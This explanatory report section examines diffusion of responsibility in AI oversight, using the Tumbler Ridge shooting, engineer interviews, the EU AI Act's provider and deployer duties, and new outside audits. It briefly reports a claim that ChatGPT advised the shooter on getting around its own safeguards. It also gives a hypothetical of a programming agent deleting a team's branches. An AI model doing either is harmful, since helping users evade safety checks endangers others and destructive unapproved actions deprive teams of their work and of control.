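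Diffusion of responsibility could still have played a part that the published accounts don't reveal. A ban removes an account from the company's view but doesn't make the person less dangerous. The shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it had a system for spotting banned users who return. If reviewers were more comfortable with a ban because they expected that system to catch her, they were less careful because of another layer of oversight. No record of such expectations has emerged from OpenAI, whereas agencies in the Southport case wrote down whom they expected to act.

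Some of the evidence may come out in court. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its own safeguards. If that is correct, the model's training also failed. The logs should show how alarming the conversations were, but only internal messages could show whether reviewers were counting on someone else to act.

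The effect of one careful layer is also harder to judge here than in the Lacey case, where looking up an invented citation would have exposed it at once. British Columbia argues that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). But that depends on what the police would have done with a warning eight months before the attack.

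### Whose job people think safety is

For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines that tell engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. Many did not think this was their job, or that they had the power or knowledge to do it. Some thought it was the job of people who worked on the product before or after them.

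Each lawyer in the Lacey case likewise treated the check as part of someone else's stage. But an engineer who writes a general-purpose component may be right that only the next company knows how people will use it. Passing the question on is then a sensible division of labour, provided that the next company knows it has the job. The interviews also predate most of today's AI agents, and they recorded engineers' beliefs, not how many problems the engineers missed.

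The 2025 analysis *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* uses company information and datasets instead of interviews. It divides the supply chain into six roles, from firms that provide computing power to people who use the finished product, and lists "dispersed responsibility" among the ways these chains cause harm. It argues that tracing a fault is unusually difficult when one model's output becomes another model's input or training data, because many different sources could have produced the same output. A company that doubts anyone could trace a failure back to it also has less to lose from skipping a check.

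In 2026, a columnist for the Canadian legal magazine Slaw kept hearing the same answers from organisations that buy AI. When asked who was responsible for AI risk, managers and lawyers would say "We have a committee", "IT says it's fine" or "We trust our people to use it responsibly". Slaw's *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility* argues that each answer is reasonable but that together they leave no one responsible for the risk.

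The second answer is the most revealing, because an IT department can confirm that a tool stores data securely, but not that its legal advice is correct. Managers who treat the security approval as if it also covered the legal advice are relying on a check that nobody has made. Lancashire police made a similar mistake about Prevent in the Southport case.

The column is anecdotal and gives no counts, and its author used generative AI to help write it. It also doesn't compare organisations that have a named owner for AI risk with those that don't, so it can't show that naming an owner leads to better checks. A committee might be more careful than a single overworked executive.

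### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to establish in advance who is responsible for what. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's credit.

| Task | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
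|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assesses and reduces the risks, tests the system and writes instructions | Prepares to use it according to the instructions |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns people with the training and authority to oversee it |
| During use | Collects and analyses information on how the system performs | Monitors the system and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
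| Serious incident | Investigates and reports to the authorities | Tells the provider at once, then the authorities |

The requirement in the last row guards against a hand-off like the one from the police to the safeguarding hub in Southport, because a deployer must do more than tell the provider. The Act also places the provider's duties on a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system it has bought, or substantially modifies it.

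A gap is most likely to appear in human oversight. A provider could build a stop button and trust the deployer to use it, while the deployer trusts that a certified system will rarely need stopping. Each could meet its formal duty and still take less care because of the other. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but being aware of that tendency does little to prevent it.

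The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Even when the law requires this double check, the second person may not really check separately, since the nurses in Sydney almost never did.

Most of these duties do not apply yet, so nobody can say how they affect the care people take. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A programming agent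 that deletes a team's branches would not normally count as high-risk, so the division of duties in the table would not cover it even after the high-risk rules take effect.

### New outside auditors

In the United States, companies and states are adding outside auditors to the evaluators who already work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year from 2028.

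An outside layer of oversight can exist without checking much. When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, the federal road safety agency was inviting developers of self-driving cars to submit voluntary reports on their own safety. Sixteen had done so, although 62 had permits to test such cars in California alone. The agency published no evaluation of the reports. The NTSB recommended making the reports mandatory and having the agency assess them.

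Even a serious audit may examine the wrong thing. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) count model-focused audits among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", practices adopted without considering how they lead to safer outcomes. Drawing on past disasters, they argue that accidents often come from the way parts interact, even when each part meets its specification. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a flight-control subsystem on its 737 MAX had already worked well on a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

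The Tempe crash supports Kroll and colleagues' criticism, since Uber's braking system did what its designers had specified. An auditor would have had to ask whether the operator could take over in the time available. But their criticism rests on individual cases, not on a comparison of audited and unaudited companies.

The new American audits have not run long enough for anyone to tell whether they make people inside the companies more or less careful. Internal testers may work harder if they expect an auditor to report what they missed, as volunteers did when experimenters promised individual feedback. They may do less if they see the auditor as a second chance to catch the same problems. The effect probably depends largely on whether the auditor examines the internal team's work or just tests the model again.

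To test whether hiring auditors makes its internal testers less careful, a company could plant known faults in test versions of a model and tell the testers that an auditor will examine only some of those versions. If the testers catch fewer faults in the versions they expect an auditor to examine, the added layer is making them less careful. A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because the six companies are setting up internal safety teams at the same time as they hire auditors. Counting the problems that auditors find would not answer the question either, since a higher count could mean weaker internal testing or better auditors.
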